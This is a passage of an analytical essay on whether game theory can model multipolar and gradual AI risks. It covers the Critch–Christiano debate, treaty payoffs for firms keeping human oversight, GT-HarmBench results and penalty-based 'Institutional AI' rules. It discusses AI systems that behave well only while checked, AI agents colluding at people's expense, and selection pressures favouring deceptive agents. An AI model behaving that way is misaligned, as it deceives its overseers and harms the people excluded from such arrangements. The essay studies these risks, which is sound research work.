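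Christiano replied that a system like this is misaligned. An AI that behaves well only while someone can check it, and otherwise acts in ways it knows will lead to its owner's death, is in his view a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. A system that makes the right decision 99.99 per cent of the time has practically no chance of making a million right decisions in a row. As in the example of twenty hand-overs, this assumes that errors are independent and that one uncorrected error is enough to cause the failure.

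A third commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano disagreed about how hard the check-ins would be. Critch seemed to imagine meetings that a small team could always hold in a few days, but that competition would pressure companies to skip. Christiano seemed to expect checking to become much harder as the systems became more capable. An agreement between companies can bring back meetings that would have worked, but holding more meetings won't help if the boards no longer understand what the AI tells them.

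Even a faithful manager might serve the company rather than its owners. Another participant pointed out that companies try to raise their share price, which can harm their shareholders. Someone may own shares in a company that pollutes their water, or in two companies that destroy each other's profits. An AI that maximised the share price would be doing what the company asked, but the shareholders might prefer a different outcome.

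Rohin Shah compared the Production Web with a similar, later story by Christiano. Critch had presented his story as a coordination failure and Christiano had presented his as an alignment failure, but Shah thought each story needed both problems and would be implausible if either were greatly reduced. He guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment, but that their personal interest in a topic mattered more. On Shah's account, better bargaining could prevent the failure even if alignment remained imperfect, which goes further than Christiano did.

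### Whether the cost of alignment is paid once

The case for a deal also depends on how much a careful company loses without one. Christiano thought it would lose very little. He estimated that a person who invests 95 per cent of their income, when the average saver invests 99 per cent, would lose about half their share of the world's wealth while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income invested, the loss is only about 31 per cent, so his estimate may have overstated the loss in Critch's favour.

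Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he worried about the early stages of competition. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture within one of them comes to value efficiency above everything else. It makes its host culture richer, and the other culture copies it to keep up. Each change is too small to prompt leaders on either side to meet. Christiano asked why this subculture would gain influence faster, since people who care about human flourishing can also work hard and invest. Critch explained how the subculture's advantage might spread, but he was less clear about where it came from.

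One possible source is the competitive disadvantage of keeping AI systems under human control. In the 2025 debate, a defender of the gradual disempowerment argument described a contest between two groups. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B gives the same instruction, but adds that people must remain in charge. The defender expected that if only the more powerful group survived, it would be Group A, and people would no longer be in charge of it.

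The sceptic turned the groups into companies and made B's starting position random, with every value from three months behind A to three months ahead equally likely. If researchers have already solved alignment, B can seek power just as effectively as A, and has almost a 50 per cent chance of winning. If they haven't, B might spend one month on alignment, with a 50 per cent chance of success. To win with people in charge, B then has to start more than a month ahead, which happens in one case in three, and its alignment work has to succeed, so its overall chance is one in six.

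The sceptic concluded that the two sides disagreed about whether B gives up resources for alignment once or continually. Suppose two coalitions start with equal resources and would otherwise grow at the same rate. If the careful coalition gives up 10 per cent of its resources once, it permanently holds 47 per cent of the total. If its resources instead shrink by 1 per cent a month relative to its rival's, it holds 35 per cent of the total after five years and 8 per cent after twenty.

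The sceptic expected the extra work of alignment to be needed only once, because aligned systems could help align their successors. The defender expected the work to continue. Even a perfectly aligned system is unsafe to trust without good evidence that it is aligned, and gathering that evidence may take a lot of work for every new system. Companies willing to release a system because it "seems aligned" would skip that work each time.

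People also disagreed about the cost of supporting humans. The sceptic noted that feeding everyone takes only about 1 per cent of the world's output, and that this share would shrink as AI made the economy larger. Another participant answered that people want more than food, and that investors compare companies rather than civilisations. If one company spends $10,000 a month on a person and five AI workers, and its rival spends the same on ten AI workers, investors would prefer the rival. The sceptic accepted that most people might lose their jobs but said this would not stop some people from staying in control and supporting the rest cheaply.

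The remedy is much easier if alignment requires only a one-time sacrifice. If A also spent a month on alignment, with the same chance of success, people would stay in charge in half of all cases, whichever company won. The companies would have to keep their agreement for only a month. If the sacrifice is ongoing, they have to keep it for as long as they compete and face all the difficulties of the repeated ten-firm game, including undetected violations.

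### Making a deal stick

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thought that AI systems might solve the cooperation problem themselves. Once each system does what its user wants, people could ask these systems to design more cooperative ones. A system that is bad at cooperating would also have a reason to change itself if it thought there was even a small chance that its rivals would do the same. FairBot illustrates this incentive, because it does as well as a program that always cheats when the opponent always cheats, and better when the opponent is another FairBot. But FairBot requires programs that can read each other's code, and Kosoy thought the question needed much more research.

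An author of *Gradual Disempowerment* was less hopeful, writing in the discussion below *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI to represent them, these AIs would not necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour.

A theorem in Kang (2026), *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, might seem to support Kosoy. It concerns AI agents that play the same game indefinitely. Each agent has a finite list of strategies that its opponents might be following, and it updates the probability of each after every round. It then picks one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays the best response to it.

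Acting on one guess is usually worse than weighing all the possibilities. Kang proves that if payoffs range from 0 to 1, the loss is at most the probability that two guesses drawn at random from the agent's beliefs would differ. An agent that gives one strategy a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent loses at most 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. At 99 per cent and 1 per cent, the limit is about 0.02. As the agents learn about one another, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, even if they were not trained together. Kang reports that the theory agrees with simulations in which copies of the language model Qwen 3.5-27B played each other in five repeated games.

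The "failures" in the title are failures to approach equilibrium, and an equilibrium can be a terrible outcome. When the ten firms play their game repeatedly, keeping oversight can be an equilibrium, but so can dropping it in every round. Reaching either one would count as a success under Kang's theorem. The theorem also assumes that every agent sees every move, which is unrealistic for oversight inside a company, and that each agent's list includes the strategy its opponents are following. It therefore gives some reason to expect AI agents to behave stably, but no reason to expect them to agree on a good outcome.

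Timing also matters. Shulman doubted that technical research on interacting AI systems would help much, because smart aligned systems could do that research later, and the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, between the people developing AI. Christiano thought that improving cooperation between existing institutions was usually worth more than such research. Critch agreed that institutional cooperation was important but argued that technical ideas could help people cooperate too. His example was the smart contract, an agreement written as a program that both parties can read and a computer network carries out automatically. No such contract backed the training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026.

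### Who signs and who is left out

A deal that leaves out some firms can still help, but the outsiders gain more from it than the members do. Suppose some firms in the ten-firm game sign a treaty to keep oversight, and the rest drop oversight.

| Firms that sign | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −7 |
| 3 | −7 | −4 |
| 4 | −6 | −3 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 |
| 9 | −1 | 2 |
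| 10 | 0 | – |

Four firms have a reason to sign, since each gets −6 instead of −7. If one refused, the other three would gain nothing from continuing, so the treaty would collapse and the firm that refused would be worse off. But a fifth firm would lose by joining, because its payoff would fall from −3 to −5. Without payments or penalties, the treaty therefore stops at four members, and the other six firms continue without oversight.

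The firms could agree that the treaty takes effect only if all ten sign. Each would then get 0 if all signed and −7 if any refused. But if one firm refused, the other nine would each do better to go ahead without it, getting −1 instead of −7. The firm that refused would get 2, so a firm that expects the others to go ahead would still do better to refuse, despite the unanimity rule.

Shulman answers that governments can force companies to comply, and that a few governments can force everyone else to comply. He accepts that this would fail if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before the great powers could stop them. Critch's subculture also escapes this enforcement because each of its gains is too small to alarm a government.

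Critch also warned that research on cooperation could make matters worse. In his 2020 survey of research areas, he wrote that even work on cooperation between competing AI systems might help machines to "cooperate and/or collude at the exclusion of humans". People might then slowly lose influence to machines that cooperate better and faster than humans do.

In the discussion of the Production Web, Critch suggested that the parts of each culture responsible for production would cooperate with one another better than the cultures as a whole would. Christiano asked for a concrete example and argued that American manufacturers that gave their methods to Chinese ones would earn less than those that sold their methods, so competition would eliminate the firms that shared. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is plausible, but it would be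 an ordinary profitable deal and doesn't show that the companies would sacrifice their owners' interests to production.

The evidence is better for the simpler claim that machines can cooperate at other people's expense. Kang cites studies in which pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level without explicitly communicating. The sellers gained, and their customers, who had no part in the arrangement, paid higher prices.

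Kosoy described a similar danger for whole societies in a comment on Critch's survey. She distinguished atomic alignment, which makes one AI system serve one user, from social alignment, which makes all AI systems together serve society. If researchers achieve neither, the future contains almost nothing of value to people. If they achieve only atomic alignment, a small minority may gain absolute power and abuse it, or rival factions may go to war. If atomic alignment is flawed, she added, it might be better for AI systems to be bad at coordinating. She was still not convinced that social alignment should be the main priority, because it might be fairly easy once atomic alignment was solved.

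Her second outcome shows that bargaining could fail as a remedy even if all four premises were true. The owners of powerful AI systems could be warned by their advisers of a ruinous conflict and reach an enforceable agreement that includes everyone whose actions matter. That agreement would leave out people whose work has lost its value. Like a laundry that can't afford to pay for the factory's filter, they would get no protection from bargaining. Kosoy thought that if there were many powerful AI systems, but far fewer of them than people, companies and governments in a free market would use their capital to gain power through AI until everyone else was irrelevant. She thought regulation was arguably the only way to prevent this. People would have to secure such regulation while their cooperation was still worth something.

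## Whether game theory can represent gradual and structural failure

The strong reading of premise (3) in the critics' reply is that no game-theoretic model could represent diffuse, gradual and structural risks. Several existing models count against this. The AI race model allows any number of teams, the selection calculation shows an industry changing even though no firm in it changes, and Greif and Laitin's quasi-parameters allow a model to represent players slowly undermining their own arrangement. A critic could accept these examples and still think that game theory misses what matters, because it is fairly easy to represent a failure that someone has already described.

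### Three meanings of "capture"

A model can capture a failure in three senses. It represents the failure if it reproduces what someone has already described. It predicts the failure if it gives a good estimate, from measurements made beforehand, of when the failure will happen or how likely it is. It aids discovery if it leads people to a failure they had not thought of.

An industry that loses human oversight illustrates the difference. At first, 90 per cent of its firms are careful and have people check their AI systems. Customers expect a human check when most firms offer one, so the benefit of oversight to a careful firm is 10 times the share of careful firms, which is initially 9. Oversight initially costs each careful firm 4, but the cost rises by 0.5 a year because waiting for people becomes more expensive as AI systems get faster. Careless firms keep entering the industry, but they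 can't grow while the benefit of oversight exceeds its cost.

The cost equals the benefit in year 10 and exceeds it in year 11. Careless firms then start to grow, which lowers the benefit of oversight for the remaining careful firms. When only half the firms are careful, the benefit is 5 and the cost is at least 9.5, so the decline speeds up. This simple model represents a sudden failure that has a gradual cause and is not the fault of any one firm.

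Predicting the timing of the decline is harder. If the cost rises by 0.6 a year, oversight stops being worthwhile in year 9, and if it rises by 0.4, in year 13. Someone would have to measure the rate, because it can't be inferred from the share of careful firms, which stays at 90 per cent until the decline begins.

No one could learn from the example that waiting for people is becoming a greater disadvantage, because its author had to suspect this before writing it down. But a model can reveal unexpected consequences of things people already know. Critch and dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists at first expected two FairBots to defect, and Armstrong and colleagues did not expect a race to be safest when no team knows any team's capabilities. Game theory is less help in finding a factor that the model leaves out.

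Being able to represent an outcome is a low standard for a theory, as repeated games show. In the ten-firm game, suppose each firm values a payoff in the next period at 0.7 times the same payoff now, and all ten drop oversight permanently if anyone breaks the established pattern. There is then an equilibrium in which all ten firms keep oversight, one in which none do, and others in which a fixed group of nine, eight, seven, six, five or four keeps it for ever while the rest do not. This is an example of the folk theorem, which says that a repeated game usually has a very large number of equilibria if the players are patient enough. A theory that allows eight different levels of oversight in the same industry fits nearly anything an observer might find there, so it predicts little without further information about what the firms expect of one another.

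### What each extension must be told

A standard game fixes its players, their options, their payoffs, what they know and the rules. Game theorists have relaxed each of these, but every extension replaces the old assumptions with new ones.

| What a standard game fixes | Extension | What the modeller must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Evolutionary games | The possible types, how success changes their numbers, and where new types come from |
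| Options | Games with unawareness | The full list of options, including those the players don't know about |
| Payoffs | Endogenous preferences | The rule by which preferences change |
| Information | Games of incomplete information | What might be true, and how likely each player thinks it is |
| The situation in which they play | Stochastic games | The possible situations, and how choices lead from one to another |
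| Rules | Mechanism design | The designer's aim, what the designer can observe, and what the designer can enforce |

In an evolutionary game, the players don't have to reason. Each type follows its own strategy, and types that do well become more common. A type's success can depend on how common it is, as it does for the careful firms above. Evolutionary games are therefore well suited to modelling selection, but a type the modeller left out can appear only if the model includes a way to generate new types.

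*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a 2023 model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines are mutants that tend to more than replace themselves, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. The mutants take over in every stable equilibrium, so all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

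This is close to the ending of Critch's Production Web, and it comes from a model that combines evolutionary game theory with the standard theory of competitive markets. So the strong form of premise (3) is false if "capture" means "represent". The result is also informative, because it is not obvious that market prices would fail to keep resources away from the mutants. But Ely and Szentes had to assume that mutants exist and that people can't reliably identify them. The model can't show whether real AI systems will be like this, which is a question for engineers.

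Games with unawareness model players who have not thought of some possibility. For example, a ministry might hand its planning to an AI system without considering that its own staff will forget how to plan. The ministry can discover this during the game and change its behaviour. But the modeller must have thought of it from the start, so modellers can't use the game to discover possibilities they have missed themselves.

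Modellers usually include changing payoffs by letting someone choose them. Hadfield and Koh suggest a game in which people first choose the preferences of their AI negotiators, and the negotiators then bargain. An owner often gains from a negotiator who is less eager for a deal, but if every owner chooses such a negotiator, they may destroy the gains they were bargaining over. An AI agent might also change its own preferences because it expects the change to help its later self serve its present goal. Both kinds of change are deliberate, much like adopting a surrogate goal. A modeller needs a different rule for a ministry whose purpose shifts over twenty years, perhaps that officials come to value whatever they are promoted for, and has to get that rule from somewhere else.

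It is also unclear how well fixed preferences describe AI systems. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models choose much as expected-utility maximizers would, and other work that casts doubt on whether the models' preferences are stable. They warn that even slight differences between how people and AI agents behave can become large in equilibrium.

Early research already included incomplete information, for instance in a model of war where each side knows only its own strength. In a stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, each choice affects both the present payoff and the situation in which the players next meet. The Oversight Game is a stochastic game. Such a game can describe a company whose ability to check its AI falls every time it skips a check. In the usual version, though, the players know how their choices change the situation.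 To represent a quasi-parameter, the modeller has to withhold that knowledge from them and specify when, if ever, they notice the effect.

The assumption that the set of players is fixed is harder to relax. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "emergent agency" for goals or capabilities that appear when harmless systems combine. If a group of AI agents begins to act like a single agent with its own aim, the number of players has changed. A modeller can add the group as another player, but only after deciding that it might form and what its aim would be.

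### Elster and Cohen on social explanation

Two interpreters of Karl Marx disagreed about a similar question in 1982. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen had defended functional explanation, which explains something by its effects. On his reading of Marx, a society has its particular property system because that system helps its technology develop.

In *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982), the social theorist Jon Elster objected to explaining an institution by its benefits without showing how those benefits keep it going. Biologists can explain a useful inherited trait this way because animals that have it tend to leave more offspring, but social theorists can seldom point to a similar mechanism. Employers may benefit when their workers quarrel, for example, but the workers might be quarrelling for reasons unrelated to their employers. Elster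 wanted Marxists to begin with individuals and to use game theory to work out how their choices combine.

Cohen replied that one can have good evidence for a functional explanation before knowing the mechanism. Suppose factories in many industries grow when larger factories would be cheaper to run, and otherwise stay small. We could reasonably conclude that they grow because size makes them cheaper to run, even without knowing whether managers planned this or competition eliminated the small ones. Cohen accepted that game theory could help explain struggles between classes. But he thought Marxism was mainly about the structure within which people make their choices, and that game theory could do little to explain that structure.

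*Premise (3)* in its strong form resembles Cohen's view of game theory, while Critch's account of agent-agnostic processes shares something with both Cohen's position and Elster's. Like Cohen, Critch thinks one can predict the outcome without knowing who will bring it about. In a further variant of the Production Web, banks automate themselves instead of losing their business, and governments demand regular reports from the automated companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract those companies, stricter countries have to follow or fall behind, and humanity still dies out. But Critch also names a mechanism, as Elster would require, which is that competition eliminates slow producers.

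*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* therefore treats the two kinds of explanation as complementary, like chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. One can attribute the extinction to many agents who each played a part, or to competitive pressure that gradually excluded people from control. The first explanation suggests giving every agent strong preferences against human extinction, and the second suggests reducing the pressure and making interactions more cooperative. Critch considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary, but says nobody has yet worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable.

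Elster's position seems stronger for AI than it was for Marxism. Cohen's inference about factories relies on many observed cases. Nobody has observed many societies losing control to AI, and Critch's invented variants can't substitute for such observations. Without them, the main reason to believe in such a process is an account of how it works. Once someone has described what firms gain from automation and what happens to those that refuse, they can usually write that account as a game.

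That game need not assume rational choice. Competition could eliminate slow firms even if no manager calculated anything, and an evolutionary game would represent this. A critic can therefore reject coherent maximizers without rejecting all of game theory.

### A taxonomy of risks between agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* shows how far the field has moved since the early research. Its contributors include Jesse Clifton, who wrote CLR's research agenda, and Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper sorts failures between AI agents by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion is when agents cooperate although people wanted them to compete.

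Hammond and colleagues add seven factors that can lead to these failures. Two of them, private information and commitment problems, are familiar from the bargaining research. Another four, selection pressures, network effects, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency, are closer to what the critics had in mind. The seventh is security. Hammond and colleagues discuss network effects in chains of delegation, where goals become distorted as they pass from one agent to the next. They also discuss selection pressures that arise when developers and users keep some AI systems and discard others, which can favour undesirable traits such as deception or aggression.

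The report also criticises the usual emphasis on equilibria. Agents that keep adapting to one another may never settle into an equilibrium. Their behaviour may instead cycle or become chaotic, so that tiny initial differences lead to very different results. In several theoretical models, chaos becomes more common as the number of learning agents grows. Hammond and colleagues knew of no examples of this in advanced AI systems, and noted that most studies used small, abstract games.

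Institutional drift has no obvious place among the three failure modes. When a government stops serving citizens whose work it no longer needs, its AI systems may be cooperating as intended. Even if the result counts as a conflict between the government and its citizens, the important part, the citizens' loss of bargaining power, happens before the conflict. Working through the taxonomy's list of factors may still help someone notice a danger in a particular system that they would otherwise have missed, but the taxonomy does not derive any of these dangers or estimate their probability.

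### Sorting AI risks into two-by-two games

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to fit AI risks into the simplest games. They began with 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository and asked GPT-5.1 which of them involved strategic interaction between several actors. It selected 604, or 37.5 per cent.

The other 62.5 per cent is not a measure of how much AI risk game theory misses. The instructions excluded single-actor failures and unreliable technology, for example, and many of those risks are neither gradual nor structural. Database entries also differ greatly in importance, so the number of entries in each group is a poor guide to how much danger it contains.

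GPT-5.1 then matched each of the 604 risks to whichever of six games seemed to fit. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, these included the Stag Hunt, in which both players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone does worst. In Battle of the Sexes, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. In Coordination, they only need to make the same choice, and in No Conflict, the same choice is best for everyone. GPT-5.1 wrote a story for each match, and 1,535 stories passed a quality check. In one, a defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same decision.

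Each risk matched three games on average, partly because GPT-5.1 had instructions to match generously. This is a problem if the game is supposed to explain the risk. For example, one cautious player can prevent the harm in Chicken but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a risk fits both games equally well, the classification does not show which remedy would work.

Cobben and colleagues gave the stories to 15 language models, most of them released in 2025. Each model advised both sides separately, and the researchers counted how often the two recommendations produced the highest combined payoff.

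| Game | Stories | Average success | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2%, 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36%, 92% |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | 20%, 85% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50%, 92% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% | 23%, 68% |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% | 96%, 100% |

Overall, the models reached the best outcome in 61 per cent of cases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always recommended cooperation and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did, although both received the same stories.

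The payoffs alone were a poor guide to what the models would recommend in a realistic setting. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models chose to defect in about 91 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas, as game theory predicts. With the stories included, that prediction would have been wrong about half the time. The models may have valued the outcomes in the stories differently from how GPT-5.1 had scored them.

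Cobben and colleagues also added text to the prompts that described an institution, such as a contract or a trusted mediator. Describing a mediator raised success across six models from 62 to 93 per cent. Describing a contract raised it by only 3 points on average and made outcomes worse in Chicken. Models that expected the other driver to swerve often went straight, and crashes rose from 6 to 38 per cent. The experiment tested how models respond to a description of an institution, not whether anyone could build a mediator that both sides would trust.

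The benchmark leaves out most of what the critics care about, because every game has two players, one round and payoffs that both players know. Cobben and colleagues acknowledge that repeated play and private information would require a different design. But they expect their findings to apply to larger groups, because one can analyze two of the players while holding the others fixed.

This does not work for the ten-firm game. When eight of the firms keep oversight, the other two each get 0 if they both keep it as well. If only one of the two drops it, that firm gets 2 and the other gets −1. If both drop it, each gets 1. The two firms do better by dropping oversight together than by keeping it, so there is no dilemma between them. The harm falls on the other eight firms, which lose 2 each. Game theorists call this two-player game Deadlock, and the benchmark does not include it. The dilemma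 appears only when the model includes at least four of the firms, so studying the industry two firms at a time would never reveal it.

### Rules that make good behaviour pay

Critch described preventing harmful processes as a mechanism design problem, and Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) try to put this into practice in *Institutional AI*. They doubt that training can make AI agents reliably safe, and point out that a group of agents can behave badly even if each one behaves well alone. They propose imposing external rules that make compliance the best option for the agents, whatever their goals.

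An agent that breaks the rules has a penalty subtracted from its payoff. If the penalty is larger than the most that any agent could gain by being the only one to break them, no agent has a reason to do so while the others comply. In the ten-firm game, a fine just above 2 is enough only if inspectors catch every violation. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed 20.

A "governance graph" organises the penalties by listing the states an agent can be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the events that move it from one to another. A monitor watches the agents' visible actions and messages, and a controller applies the penalties. Agents can return to full activity after a period of good behaviour. The simplest version has only two states, active and suspended, so it would punish a small pricing irregularity in the same way as a cartel.

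Pierucci and colleagues argue that this makes safety easier to check. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, any of which might behave badly together, but the rules need checking only once, however many agents there are. One check is enough only while the gain from breaking the rules stays below the penalty. Suppose the fine is 3 and the gain starts at 2 but grows by 0.2 a year as AI becomes more useful. The gain equals the fine after five years and exceeds it from then on. Because the graph stays fixed while the agents interact, a rule that worked when someone checked it can fail later without changing, a problem called institutional drift. To prevent this, the designers would have to keep measuring the gain and revising the fine.

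The proof also shows only that compliance is an equilibrium, whereas the paper claims that it becomes each agent's dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. Consider two AI systems that each get 3 if both keep a deal and 1 if both cheat. A system that cheats alone gets 4 and leaves the other with −2. The gain from cheating a partner who keeps the deal is 1, so a fine of 2 satisfies the condition in the proof. But if both cheat and pay the fine, each gets −1, and a system that switched to keeping the deal while the other still cheated would get −2. Mutual cheating therefore remains an equilibrium. A fine above 3 would remove it, so a designer who knows about the problem can easily fix it.

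Another difficulty is that agents that learn by trial and error may not reach the equilibrium the rules were designed to produce. Hammond and colleagues mention a study of automated bidders in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In theory, every bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. The automated bidders sometimes behaved unstably, and their bids did not settle at those values.

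*Institutional AI* improves on the early research by treating the rules as something people can change. But the people designing the rules have to know in advance which actions to prohibit, which signals reveal those actions and how much agents gain from them. They also need enough power to enforce penalties, and competitive erosion and institutional drift both threaten that power.

### Whether simulations do better

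One alternative is to use models that don't rely on equilibria, such as system dynamics, which the engineer Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s. The modeller writes equations for how quantities such as population or capital raise and lower one another, and doesn't have to represent anyone's choices. System dynamics is therefore well suited to describing gradual change and feedback, and Sahoo's equations for human capacity and delegation to AI have the same form.

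The best-known example is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used such a model to argue that continued economic growth would lead to collapse in the twenty-first century. Researchers at the University of Sussex replied that adding steady technical progress to parts of the model that lacked it would postpone the collapse indefinitely. The model's equations could not show which assumption about technology was right. Sahoo's equations likewise cannot show whether it is right to assume that lost capacity never recovers.

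An agent-based simulation instead gives each of many agents a rule and computes what happens when they interact. Thomas Schelling published an early version in 1971. His agents live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even when they would be content to be in a minority, they often end up in sharply segregated neighbourhoods. No agent aimed at this diffuse outcome, and few people would have guessed it from the rule. Simulations can therefore help researchers discover consequences, as games can, and they can include far more agents than anyone could analyse by hand.

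However, their results depend on the rules, which are uncertain for AI agents. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, language models played a cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. Groups of GPT-4 models started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60 per cent. A simulation of an AI economy could give opposite forecasts depending on which company's model it used, and companies replace their models every few months. More realistic agents also make a simulation more expensive and harder to understand.

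Experiments can supply some of the missing numbers. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and tested how well it could still answer factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of more than 5 per cent of the remaining accuracy per rewrite. Modelling a delegation cascade requires measurements of this kind, although this one comes from an old model and a task that required changes in style.

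*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses imagined scenarios, without calculations, to explore what could go wrong when AI agents interact in an electricity network and in a welfare system. In the electricity network, trading agents might all follow the same signals, collude on prices or develop their own means of communication. In the welfare system, agents might end up giving people something like a social credit score. The paper also considers slow erosion, such as the growing political division that it attributes partly to social media. This method is probably the best suited to finding factors that a model leaves out, because it doesn't require starting with a complete list of players and options, though a plausible scenario may still be very unlikely.

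Game theory has an advantage in estimating what a new policy would do. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas warned that relationships observed under one policy may disappear under another, because people change their behaviour in response. A system dynamics model fitted to ten years of declining oversight might describe the decline well, but it would have no basis for estimating the effect of an untried fine. A game at least shows whether the fine exceeds the gain from dropping oversight. But it assumes that firms would notice the fine and respond, while a simulation could include firms that continue out of habit.

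So far, the alternatives to game theory seem to make different assumptions without predicting any better. In the industry where oversight stops being worth its cost after about ten years, a game theorist, a system dynamics modeller and a simulation author would all need to know how quickly the cost of waiting for people was rising. An error of 0.1 in that rate would change each forecast by about two years.
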